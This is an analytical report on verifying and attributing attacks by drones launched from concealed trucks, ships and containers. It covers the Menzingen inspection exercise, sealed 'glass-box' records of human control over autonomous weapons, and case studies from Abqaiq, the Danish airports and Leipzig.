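Those explanations come from the force that made the seizures, which has reason to make its intelligence look good. Seizures are also a biased sample because they leave out the boats that got through, and nobody knows how many did. The seizures can show that intelligence prompted these searches, but not that it finds most shipments. Russia's FSB also credited informants and surveillance for the drones it reported finding in 2026. In all these accounts, the authorities chose a ship, boat or person before they looked at the cargo.

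### Searching a declared site: the Menzingen experiment

Inspectors at a declared military site have far less to search than inspectors of commercial traffic. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes an inspection that researchers and the Swiss army rehearsed on 8 March 2023 at a former air-defence base near Menzingen in Switzerland. Six inspectors tried to confirm that the base held no nuclear weapons, under an imaginary agreement to remove them from storage sites near the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them. The base measured about 600 by 400 metres and had 32 hardened bunkers.

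The inspection followed these steps:

1. On 6 March the inspecting side announced that it would arrive in Lucerne, without naming the site it wanted to see.
2. On the morning of 8 March it named Menzingen. From then on, the rules forbade the owner to move out any vehicle or container large enough to hold a weapon.
3. The inspectors walked around the base for a little over an hour, comparing the buildings with the owner's diagram.
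4. They chose two bunkers, received floor plans and went inside.
5. They measured radiation from two objects that the owner did not have to open.

On the walk, the inspectors found several structures that were missing from the diagram. The hosts, following a script, refused to let them into two of these. The inspectors photographed and measured the door of one, a bunker that looked identical to those on the owner's list. Podvig concluded that inspectors should have the right to enter every building on a site after the owner has covered any sensitive equipment.

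Scientists had put radiation sources in some of the containers to test what would happen if something looked wrong. One measurement was anomalous, and the inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons, although the base held none. Even a cooperative owner with nothing to hide can fail such an inspection, so an agreement needs a procedure for resolving such results.

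If the owner had hidden a weapon in one of the 32 bunkers, searching two at random would have had a 6 per cent chance of finding it. That is only about three times the share of sea containers that CBP scans. But a team allowed into every building could search all 32 in a few days, which no team could do with a country's freight.

Container launchers would be easier to check than nuclear warheads in some ways. They are large, and an inspector who is allowed to look inside does not need a radiation detector. Podvig found that visual inspection worked surprisingly well. The inspectors also learned a good deal by lifting one end of a box to judge its weight and by tapping it to hear whether it was hollow.

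Advance notice would be a bigger problem. The model rules required at least 24 hours' notice before the inspectors reached Lucerne, and the owner could have immediately begun emptying every base within reach of the city. To watch Menzingen during this period, the organisers approached six satellite companies, but only two could supply suitable images in time. Cloud hid the base from ordinary cameras in the days before the inspection, although a radar satellite detected what may have been a vehicle on an exit ramp. Nuclear weapons move in guarded convoys that are hard to miss, whereas a container launcher could leave on one ordinary lorry.

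The exercise also covered only a site its owner had declared. Podvig notes that confirming the absence of nuclear weapons from a whole country would require opening virtually any facility to inspection at short notice. For container launchers, that would include every freight depot, port and warehouse. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections at undeclared sites, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

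A state can also offer evidence without a treaty. Patton and Podvig, in *Verification Without a Treaty*, suggest that a government could make a public promise, publish the procedure for checking it and use a public source of random numbers to choose which missile silo to open for satellites. An owner of container launchers could do the same with launchers parked at its bases. This would show that those launchers were not at sea on a merchant ship, but not that the owner had declared every launcher it has.

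### What border officers and treaty inspectors may do

Customs officers enforce their own country's law on goods entering or leaving it. The American statute on the Container Security Initiative (govinfo) provides for searches of risky containers in foreign ports only if the containers are bound for the United States. If the host government refuses a search, American officials can either forbid the carrier to load the container or search it themselves when it arrives. They have no such power over a container going from Shanghai to Karachi.

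Treaty inspectors have only the rights that the inspected state has granted. They may enter military bases that are closed to foreign customs officers, but they look for items covered by the treaty, at agreed places and with escorts. They normally cannot seize what they find.

Border officers and inspectors also have different aims. Officers want to keep a weapon out of the country, and they can act on a secret tip without explaining it to anyone. Seizing a launcher may prevent an attack even if it doesn't prove which state sent it. Inspectors need evidence that other governments will accept, so the Menzingen team recorded measurements that both sides had confirmed.

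Border checks therefore protect a country from launchers that others send. They do little to verify what a state keeps at home, because its own customs service has no reason to report the army's launchers to a rival. Border checks could support treaty verification if a customs service found a loaded launcher in commercial freight. Its government could then present the launcher to the treaty's members as evidence of a violation. To rule out fabrication, it would have to let their experts examine the launcher and give them enough detail about the discovery.

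### Trucks and weapons that never cross a border

Operation Spiderweb largely avoided both kinds of search. The loaded trucks set off from inside Russia, so they did not have to cross a border to reach the air bases. An arms control inspector would also have had no right to search the SBU's freight company in Chelyabinsk, because nobody would have declared it.

Shipments to the Houthis suggest that assembly near the place of use is becoming more common. More than 80 per cent of the goods seized on the way to them in 2024 and 2025 were materials for producing weapons, according to a Century Foundation database cited in EconoTimes' *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly* (2026). That figure covers only seized goods, so it could partly reflect which cargoes are easier to catch. Finished weapons are still shipped too. *Yemeni forces intercept Houthi weapons being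 smuggled from coast* (Mostafa, 2026) reports a seizure in Shabwa province in October, and Khabar Agency's *Yemeni Security Forces Intercept Drone Components Bound for Houthi Militia* (2026) reports one of drone parts in November.

Weapons shipped as parts are harder to identify, even when officers open the right box. A missile in a launch tube is plainly a weapon, but an officer who finds motors, batteries and circuit boards has to work out what someone will build from them. A treaty limit on launchers would not cover the parts until someone had assembled them into a launcher.

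Inside a country, police can narrow a search by place, much as a tip narrows it at a port. Suppose 300 lorries a day stop within five kilometres of a bomber base, and guards have a quick check that wrongly flags about 1 per cent of them. Following up three false alarms a day would be manageable. But if the drones could fly 50 kilometres, the area would be 100 times larger. With the same density of traffic, the guards would face 30,000 lorries and 300 false alarms a day.

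## Finding out whether a weapon attacked without human control

Nobody can inspect a drone and be sure that it will never choose its own target. The main proposals are therefore to check after an attack whether a person controlled it, using sealed records or the wreckage. Sealed records would suit an army that wants to prove it followed the rules, but they would be much less useful when drones are launched from a hidden truck, because the drones' owner may have kept no records and may deny launching the attack.

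### Why inspection beforehand fails

As Altmann points out, a drone's owner can load different software after the inspector has left. Sometimes the owner would not need new software. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) considers a weapon that already finds, tracks and ranks targets but waits for a person to approve the attack. Changing one software setting could remove the need for approval.

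The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an official advisory body, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of its 2021 final report. To verify compliance, states would have to show foreign inspectors their weapons' code at short notice, and NSCAI thought they were unlikely to accept the security risk.

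The commission also opposed a ban for other reasons, including its expectation that Russia and China would not keep their promises. Its technical argument is sound, but it concerns proving what a weapon can do, which is a different task from checking who controlled a past attack. For the second task, the commission suggested that weapons could produce records that outsiders can authenticate, and that inspectors could spot-check those records when they suspect a violation.

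No instrument can measure whether a drone's software will wait for an order before attacking, and researchers still have no accepted way to inspect the software itself. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this problem with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Inspectors under the INF Treaty, for example, could measure neutrons to tell a permitted SS-25 missile from a banned SS-20.

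In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) proposes a treaty that would require an accountable person to decide on every use of force. A state could then prove that it had complied in a particular attack, and inspectors would not have to prove that no autonomous mode was hidden in the code.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann designed a way to check such a rule using a hash, a short code that a mathematical function computes from a file. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a common function that turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the text. A treaty body could therefore store the hash of an attack video without learning anything about the attack.

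The scheme works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box" at the station, so called because anyone may know how it works, stores a hash of the recording and the time of the command to attack.
3. Immediately after the attack, the station sends this hash and time to another glass box on the weapon. The weapon's box also stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data.
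4. Inspectors from the treaty body visit from time to time, check the boxes and download the hashes. The state keeps the recordings.
5. Later, the treaty body asks for the recording of a particular attack, computes its hash and compares the result with the one it holds.

Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the recording no longer helps an enemy.

Suppose a drone fires a missile at a radar vehicle one afternoon in March, and the boxes store these times:

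| Time | Event | Stored in |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:14.0 | Operator orders the attack | Station's box |
| 14:05:14.6 | Drone fires | Drone's box |
| 14:05:15.2 | Station's hash reaches the drone | Drone's box |

Inspectors download the hashes in April. In November another government complains that the drone acted alone, and the treaty body asks for the recording. If the recording's hash matches the one inspectors downloaded, nobody has edited the recording since the box sealed it. The order came 0.6 seconds before the shot, so it could have caused the shot, and the station's hash in the drone's box shows that the drone and station were in contact. If the drone had fired at 14:05:13.5, the order could not have been the cause. If the two clocks could differ by a second, however, a gap of 0.6 seconds would not show that the order came first.

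A matching hash does not show that the original recording was genuine. An owner could let software choose the target and have someone press a button on cue. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. They aim to make the evidence hard to forge. Matching records from the station and the weapon would help, because a forger would have to falsify both before the boxes sealed them.

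Even an authentic recording may leave doubt about how much the operator decided. If it shows one person approving 40 targets in a minute, that person spent an average of a second and a half on each. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and otherwise to hold fire. An army that uses recognition software to point out targets would find that standard hard to accept.

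The treaty body could check a random sample of attacks instead of every one. Suppose a state records 5,000 attacks in a year and 50 of the recordings would fail the check. Examining 300 at random would give about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one failure. If only one recording would fail, the chance is 6 per cent. Altmann would therefore also let the body investigate suspicious attacks, such as a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control. Random checks cannot find a weapon that its owner never registered.

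Altmann thinks the equipment would cost little, because armed forces already record remote attacks and the hashing software exists. He sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. An army in a long war might still regard year-old footage as sensitive, since it could reveal how operators find targets and how well their cameras work.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

A one-way attack drone would destroy its own glass box. For such weapons, Altmann describes a variant in which the drone sends its data to the control station just before it attacks, and equipment there computes and stores both hashes. Inspectors would then have no box on the weapon to compare with the station's. The owner would hold all the equipment, which would make a false record easier to prepare.

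The drone also has to send this data when jamming is most likely. If a pilot clicks on a vehicle and the link then fails, leaving terminal guidance to finish the attack, the sealed record would end with the click. It could prove that a person had chosen that vehicle, but not that the drone hit it.

Altmann wrote in 2024 that the rules for self-destructing weapons still needed working out. This gap is serious for concealed launchers because many carry one-way attack drones.

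### Inspecting the hardware and protecting approved code

Mittelsteadt tries to make inspection before an attack less intrusive. The owner would open to inspectors only the parts of a weapon that control its critical functions, which he calls verification zones. On a drone that carries missiles, inspectors would examine the release mechanism and trace where its orders come from, but would have no reason to look at the fuel system. If an order to fire could come from a closed part, they would have to assume that AI might send it.

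A small program called a checkpoint could sit between the open and closed parts. It might let navigation software pass on a target's coordinates but block any order to fire that did not come from a person. Inspectors could read this short program instead of the whole system. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing weapons would need substantial redesign to be divided this way, and that greater openness could help hackers.

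The division works worst for one-way attack drones because they attack by steering into the target, whereas a drone that carries missiles has a release mechanism separate from its steering. Inspectors would have to examine the one-way drone's flight controls too, and the owner would lose much of the secrecy the method is meant to protect.

Looking for specialised AI chips is quicker and reveals less. It could help identify large weapons that need fast image processing. However, ordinary processors can also run AI, and Mittelsteadt accepts that they may be enough for small drones. An AI chip might also be used only for navigation. He recommends the method as a first check to help inspectors decide where to look more closely.

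Mittelsteadt also suggests ways to detect later changes to the software:

- **Hashing the approved code.** Inspectors keep the hash and compare it with a new one at the next visit. This detects the smallest change without revealing the code, but it cannot distinguish a harmless update from a new attack mode. The owner could also load forbidden software and remove it between visits. A device on the weapon could transmit fresh hashes more often, but its signals might reveal where the weapon is.
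- **Scrambling the code.** The program still runs, but inspectors cannot easily understand it, so they can keep a copy and compare it later. Mittelsteadt reported in 2021 that people could break the best available scrambling in about a day.
- **Monitoring electronic emissions.** Computers give off faint radiation as they run. A sensor would learn the normal pattern and report departures from it, without reading the code. In an experiment funded by the American military research agency DARPA, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. Ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers could all disturb the pattern, and a combat drone may meet each of them.

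### Signs of autonomy in combat and wreckage

Investigators can look for some evidence without the owner's cooperation. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues that states should study how drones behave in combat and collect the many that crash.

| Sign | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction faster than a person's | Software was in control at that moment | Terminal guidance reacts just as fast after a person has chosen the target |
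| More drones than operators could handle | Software controlled or coordinated them | The drones may have followed preset routes |
| No radio receiver | Nobody could send orders by radio after launch | The drone may have flown to fixed coordinates or used a cable |
| No AI processor | The drone probably could not choose targets | An ordinary processor may be enough |
| Flight logs, images and video | What the drone saw and when it received commands | Someone may have encrypted, erased or altered them |

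Reaction speed is more useful for choosing which attacks to investigate than for deciding whether a drone chose its own target. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drones chose their own targets, and unusually fast reactions appear in 90 per cent of those drones and 20 per cent of the piloted ones. Investigators would flag 90 autonomous drones and 180 piloted ones, so only a third of the flagged drones would be autonomous. The delay between a target's first appearance and the start of the attack is stronger evidence than the speed of the last turn, because a pilot using terminal guidance still needs time to choose a target.

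A large number of drones is convincing evidence of an attack without human control only if the drones also adapted to events. Sixty drones could hit 60 parked aircraft within a minute by flying to coordinates that someone entered beforehand. If the base moved two of the aircraft after the launch, strikes on the empty parking places would show that the drones were following coordinates. The drones would need pilots or recognition software to find the aircraft in their new positions.

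A missing receiver is among the strongest signs that a drone attacked without human control, as with Russia's V2U, but only if the drone could also recognise targets. A drone with neither a receiver nor target recognition flies a preset course.

Kallenborn treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence against autonomy, which is reasonable for a large aircraft that has to find moving vehicles. Mittelsteadt's warning about ordinary processors is more convincing for small drones, especially when the target is a parked bomber with a distinctive shape.

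Logs could provide the most direct evidence if investigators can read them. Commercial drones often have known parts and software, but military drones may have strong encryption or destroy themselves to keep investigators out. Kallenborn would therefore combine the wreckage with other evidence, such as intercepted orders and a government's statements about its use of autonomy.

Showing that a weapon can attack without human control does not prove that it did, as a case from Libya illustrates. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. A sealed record of the mission could have shown whether an operator chose the targets.

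### A drone launched from a hidden truck

Suppose a truck near an airfield releases 20 quadcopters. Seventeen explode among the aircraft, three crash mostly intact, and the truck burns. No state has declared the drones.

Sealed records would help only if the attacker had kept them and wanted to share them. A covert service could not let foreign inspectors visit its truck to check glass boxes before the attack, and its recordings might expose its pilots, routes and communications. If a treaty required such records, a member that admitted the attack but could not produce them would have violated the treaty. If the member denied the attack, the treaty body would first have to establish who sent the truck.

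A service that later claims credit for an attack could still make its evidence more credible. Altmann suggests that, even before a treaty exists, a trusted intermediary could hold hashes of recordings and later confirm that the recordings are authentic. Ukraine's SBU, which published video from Operation Spiderweb, could have deposited the hash of every drone's full recording on the day of the attack. Outsiders could then have checked that nobody edited the recordings before publication. But a service acting voluntarily could leave out recordings from drones that lost contact, which investigators most need to know about.

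Mittelsteadt's zones and checkpoints would not help, because nobody could have inspected the drones beforehand. His other methods might help with the three that crashed. Investigators could get some idea of what software these drones could run by examining their processors. If the drones belonged to a declared type and their code could be extracted, investigators could also compare its hash with the approved one. A match would show that a drone carried the approved version when investigators examined it. If the hashes differed, investigators would know only that someone had changed the code, possibly the victim's own technicians.

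Kallenborn's signs might also fail to show whether a weapon attacked without human control. For example, a crashed drone with a camera, a mobile modem and an ordinary processor could have used full remote control, terminal guidance or perhaps a simple autonomous search. Mobile network records could narrow the possibilities. If commands kept reaching the drone until two seconds before impact, a pilot was probably flying it. If all traffic stopped two minutes before impact, software probably flew it the rest of the way, but a person might already have chosen the target.

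The victim controls the wreckage and the network records. It may want to portray the attackers as reckless, or to hide how badly its defences failed, and it can choose which drones outsiders see. Sometimes no drone survives intact, as in Russia's account of the 2026 plot near Moscow. Where drones survive, an international team could copy their memory in front of witnesses and immediately compute a hash of the copy. This would expose later tampering, but not tampering before the team arrived.

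Terminal guidance can leave doubt about whether a person chose the target, even when every record is genuine. Suppose a pilot clicks on one bomber, the link drops, smoke hides the aircraft, and the drone hits another bomber 60 metres away. Investigators can establish from the recording and the wreckage that the pilot chose one bomber and the drone hit another. If the pilot's order covered any bomber in that row, a person arguably chose the target. If it covered only the first aircraft, the software either made an error or selected a new target.

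A useful mission record would therefore include the image the pilot saw, the object or group the pilot approved, and what the software was set to do if it lost the target. The last item matters most because a drone set to abandon the attack probably hit the other bomber by mistake, while one set to look for a similar aircraft selected its own target.

### Why monitoring data centres does not reach munitions

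Much research on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centres, where companies train and run the most powerful models. Baker studied rules for training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on large-scale AI and notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Recognising a parked bomber is one such use.

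Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 advanced AI chips. A data centre with 100 such chips fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward signs, so it can be as hard to find as a launcher disguised as freight.

Munitions are far below that scale. If a drone's computer uses 20 watts, 10 megawatts would run 500,000 of them, and computers in stored drones use no power at all. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their study, which may be all a small drone needs. Once someone has trained the recognition software, an army can copy it onto any number of drones without using a data centre again.

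Some researchers want to build the checks into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adding a secure processor that could prove how an AI chip has been used or block forbidden uses. States might use it to show that their drones require human approval. They call the use of binding rules in weapons "quite speculative", because an owner could swap in an unrestricted chip when war began. They add that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. The builder of a covert drone could avoid the system by buying a chip without the secure processor.

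Fujimoto and Benz suggest that computing power may be more closely linked to risk in military AI than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this. If they are right, limits on computing power could restrain some military systems. The idea is plausible for software that plans operations or advises commanders, but it fits small attack drones poorly, because much of their danger comes from their numbers and how close to the target they launch.

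### What researchers have tested

The most relevant new experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), measured the electric current drawn by a single data-centre chip. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, then looked for departures from that pattern. The method detected almost all the forbidden training, including training disguised to avoid detection, with few false alarms. It could fail without warning if the operator secretly ran training while inspectors were recording the permitted work.

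Kimpson also describes two experiments from 2026 in which software learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work. The software was accurate overall, but it missed much of the training when that work was disguised in some ways it had not seen before.

Kimpson's method worked, which makes Mittelsteadt's similar proposal to monitor emissions more credible. But the chip stayed in one known place, and Kimpson assumed that the chip's operator could not touch the sensor. A drone's owner would have access to the sensor for months, and the drone would vibrate and face jamming in flight before it exploded.

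In the glass-box scheme, each side may distrust equipment the other has built. To address this, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that inspectors can ask for parts of it later. Optical splitters would let the owner see exactly what the inspectors receive, so the two sides would not have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. A drone control station might be able to use similar equipment, but a small quadcopter has little room for it.

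People routinely use hashes and examine captured drones. The methods for detecting forbidden software from emissions or electric current have worked in experiments. The complete glass-box scheme, Mittelsteadt's zones and checkpoints, and chips that enforce arms control rules inside drones are still designs.

Altmann recommends testing the glass boxes first in simulations and then on real hardware with governments' help, as Britain and Norway did with methods for verifying nuclear disarmament. In the most useful trial for one-way attack drones, testers would cut the link during the last kilometre, and inspectors would try to work out who chose the target using only the sealed record and the wreckage.

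## Attributing an attack from a concealed launcher

Proving that a person chose the target leaves open whom that person worked for. When a missile rises from a military base, its starting point usually identifies its owner. A truck or merchant ship could belong to almost anyone, so investigators have to answer four questions separately:

1. Where did the weapon take off?
2. Who made it?
3. Who launched it?
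4. Which state, if any, is legally responsible?

Ukraine launched Spiderweb's drones from inside Russia and openly said so, but an investigator who knew only the launch location might have started looking for a Russian group.

In *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), Edwards, O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026) similarly distinguish between where the hardware came from, who launched it, and whether a government was directing a campaign. On the last point, they acknowledge a risk that researchers are mistaking unconnected acts by several intelligence services, another country and hired criminals for a single campaign.

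### When a state is legally responsible

The usual starting point is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the official acts of its organs, including its army and intelligence services. Under Article 7, it is still responsible when an officer exceeds orders.

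Under Article 8, the conduct of a private person, such as a hired saboteur, counts as a state's own if the person is "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. If an intelligence officer pays a criminal to launch drones at a particular airfield, the officer's state is responsible for the attack.

A state's control over the attackers is harder to prove. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of the laws of war, because nobody had proved that it had "effective control" of the operations concerned. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but the International Court kept to its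 stricter test in 2007. A state that gives an armed group container launchers is therefore not automatically responsible for every attack the group makes with them, although supplying them may break other rules.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for an attack afterwards if it acknowledges and adopts the attackers' conduct as its own, which requires more than praising them.

Neither a ship's flag nor its registered owner makes a state responsible for a launch from the deck, and a state is not responsible for an attack merely because the truck that launched it was parked there. However, in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The same rules apply to autonomous weapons, because the people who decide to launch them still act on someone's behalf.

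Courts can demand more proof than governments do. The United States blamed Iran for the mine that damaged the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* in 1988, citing other mines in the area whose serial numbers matched Iranian ones. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and refused to accept the American attacks on Iranian oil platforms as self-defence.

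### What a hidden launcher takes away and leaves behind

Hiding a launcher in a civilian vehicle removes some of the evidence investigators normally rely on, but it also creates new evidence, because somebody has to buy, register and drive the vehicle.

| Evidence | What investigators may lose | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path | A long radar track; a launch point that identifies a country | Witnesses and cameras close to the target |
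| Wreckage and part numbers | Military serial numbers; the radio, if the weapon is autonomous | Sales records for commercial parts; stored maps or target images |
| Abandoned launcher | Military markings; almost everything, if it burns | Chassis or container numbers, fingerprints and DNA |
| Ownership and movements | A military unit as the owner; a driver who knows the plan | Registrations, port and toll records; a driver who can describe the customer |
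| Communications | The pilot's link, if the weapon is autonomous | Messages that arranged the journey; a signal that started the launch |
| Finance | Ordinary military spending records | Rent, wages, insurance and freight bills |
| Intelligence | Signs of a military unit preparing to fire | Suppliers and helpers who may talk |
| Public claims | An obvious owner who cannot deny the launch | Details that only the attacker would know |

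### Flight paths at Khmeimim and Abqaiq

On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked Russia's Khmeimim air base and its naval facility at Tartus, both in Syria. Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down seven and took electronic control of six, three of which landed intact. It said it used data from the captured drones to locate a launch site near Muazzar, a village in an opposition-held part of Idlib province.

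The ministry then went beyond this evidence and argued that the attackers must have had help from a technologically advanced country. It also mentioned that an American patrol aircraft had been flying between the two bases at the time. The Pentagon denied any involvement and said that the Islamic State group had often used armed drones built from commercial technology. Vladimir Putin later said that Russia knew who had organised the attack and that it was not Turkey, but he named nobody. The captured drones were good evidence of where the attack began, but they could not show who had paid for it.

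Yemen's Houthi movement immediately claimed the attack on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant and Khurais oil field on 14 September 2019, saying it had sent ten drones. Saudi Arabia displayed wreckage that it said came from 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. It said they had flown in from the north, although Yemen lies to the south. UN experts on Yemen concluded in January 2020 that the Houthis had not launched the attack, because the weapons had not come from the direction of Yemen and probably could not have flown that far.

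Ruling out the Houthis was easier than proving who carried out the attack. American analysts determined that one drone had passed over a point about 200 kilometres north-west of the plant, but they could not pinpoint the launch site from this. In December 2019 the UN Secretariat could not confirm that the weapons were Iranian, but by June 2020 it had concluded that the cruise missiles, or parts of them, were of Iranian origin. Britain, France and Germany had already blamed Iran within ten days of the attack, saying there was no other plausible explanation, but Iran denied responsibility.

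A concealed launcher would have weakened the experts' case for clearing the Houthis. Their argument about range depends on the attacker firing from territory it holds. If the wreckage had included a burnt-out truck in the desert north of Abqaiq, the weapons' direction and range would have been consistent with an attack by almost any group able to get a truck there.

### Wreckage, launchers and drivers

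Investigators start tracing a part from its serial number. They ask the manufacturer who bought it, then ask each buyer who bought it next, until the records stop. Kallenborn mentions Conflict Armament Research, which traces drone parts this way. A military component may lead to one army's supply depot, but a commercial motor may lead to a shop that sold thousands. Several parts from the same order are more useful than one, especially if the buyer also appears in the freight records.

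Investigators can also compare the weapon's explosive, detonator, wiring and any software they recover with those used in earlier attacks. An autonomous drone's stored target images could match those in another drone.

Investigators can use a shipping container's identification code, which has four letters and seven digits, to find its registered owner and help reconstruct its journey. If shipping records place the genuine container in another port on the day of the attack, the attackers copied its code, and investigators can ask who had seen the genuine container.

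An unwitting driver can say who hired him, how they paid and where he collected the load, though he cannot name the service behind the attack. His phone may confirm his account. The authorities should record that account before they publish their own theory, so that the theory cannot shape his answers.

### Ships near Danish airports

A suspected drone closed Copenhagen Airport for four hours on 22 September 2025 and disrupted 190 flights, according to Edwards and colleagues. Over the next four days, people reported drones at Aalborg, Billund, Esbjerg and Sønderborg airports. BISI's *Drones on NATO’s Northern Flank* quotes Danish police describing a culprit with "the capabilities, the will and the tools" to show off. The defence minister, Troels Lund Poulsen, called it a hybrid attack, meaning hostile action short of open war, and said the drones had taken off locally. He had no evidence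 of a direct link to Russia, but he had not ruled Russia out, as GPS Daily's headline *Denmark says drone incursions were professional, rules out Russia* wrongly claimed.

Suspicion fell on Russia's "shadow fleet", tankers of uncertain ownership that help the country evade sanctions. Burrows (2026), in *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe*, reports that several were near Copenhagen on 22 September, including the *Boracay*, which then sailed around Denmark as more drone sightings came in. French forces boarded the ship at the end of the month, and President Macron said he could not rule out its involvement.

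The IISS researchers compared 144 reported incidents in Europe with ship movements. They used satellite radar as well as AIS, the signal ships broadcast to give their identity and position, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russian Shadow Fleet Vessels Play a Role in Drone Incursions*. Edwards and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that Russia ran a drone campaign over Europe, but only "likely" that ships launched some of the drones. Some coverage applied "highly likely" to the ship launches.

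Dronewatch, a website that investigates drone sightings, rejects the link between Russia's shadow fleet and the drones. According to The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia’s “shadow fleet” to drones in Europe*, Dronewatch replied that the IISS had no intercepted control signal, wreckage or video connecting any drone to any ship, and that some of the suspected ships were more than 100 kilometres away. Danish police said in June 2026 that none of the shadow-fleet vessels they had inspected was connected to the sightings.

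Investigators cannot rule out a ship just because it was far from a drone sighting. Edwards and colleagues give the Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone, a range of 500 kilometres and a speed of 90 to 130 kilometres an hour. At those speeds it would take 46 to 67 minutes to fly 100 kilometres, so investigators should look at where ships were about an hour before the sighting. But searching within 100 kilometres covers 100 times the area of searching within ten, and in busy waters that area will often contain a suspicious ship by chance. A fair test would compare how often suspicious ships were in range on nights with sightings and on similar nights without any.

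The dispute begins with whether there were any drones. Dronewatch and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examined 61 sightings across Europe in the autumn of 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) says that at least 14 reports turned out to be aircraft, helicopters, ships or stars. Edwards and colleagues reply that Europe's radars were too poor to confirm real drones either, which is a good reason not to dismiss the sightings but is not evidence for them. They also say that a high number of false reports fits a Russian plan to create confusion, but a nervous public would produce the same reports without any plan.

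Denmark's Defence Command confirmed drones in Danish airspace in September and October 2025 but did not blame Russia. Dronewatch says the recorded drones were hobby quadcopters that could not have flown in from ships in the North Sea. No government has publicly linked a particular shadow-fleet vessel to a particular incident.

The evidence was much better in February 2026, when Swedish forces jammed a drone near the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*. The Swedish military assessed that the drone had come from the *Zhigulevsk*, a Russian spy ship. Because the Russian state owns the ship, investigators did not have to find out who had hired the crew.

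### Communications, money and claims

Investigators can use a control link to trace a drone to its operator. If the signal travelled over a mobile network, the operator's SIM card has a purchase record and the network has a log of connections, which may show a server abroad. A fully autonomous weapon may have no such link in flight, but its planners still have to test it, move it and tell it when to start, and they may use phones or computers to do so.

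Investigators can use payment records to link people who never met. A freight company needs a bank account, and a driver who thinks the job is genuine expects normal wages. Investigators may trace a payment only as far as a front company or an exchange that holds no reliable names, but they could still link two attacks that used the same account.

Intelligence can directly identify who ordered an attack, for example through an informant who heard the order. But if three governments cite the same informant, they have only one source.

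A public claim of responsibility is useful for attribution when the claimant knows something that nobody has published. The Houthis' claim to have attacked Abqaiq with ten drones fails this test, because the wreckage came from 25 weapons. Investigators should therefore withhold a few details, such as the number of unexploded drones, until they have questioned anyone who claims an attack.

### The armed drones at Leipzig

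On the evening of 4 August 2026, authorities at Leipzig/Halle Airport found a drone with explosives and a detonator between Ukrainian Antonov cargo planes, which carry military supplies for Ukraine. The Irish Examiner's *Germany blames Russia for drone attack at Leipzig airport* reports that the charge weighed 600 grams and that the detonator appeared to have failed. A police bomb squad made the drone safe.

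The number of drones is less certain. Two days later, according to Express' *Anschlag durch „fremde Mächte“?* (2026), federal prosecutors said a second one had probably collided with a cargo plane in the air, but investigators came to doubt this. On 14 August they found another drone at the edge of the airport, with traces of the military explosive hexogen. A later newspaper report said the attackers had prepared three drones and that two were destroyed during take-off. Federal police thought there might have been more. None of the accounts mentions a truck or container, so Leipzig may not have involved a concealed commercial launch platform. It still raised the same problem of identifying the sender, because the attackers operated the drones near the airport.

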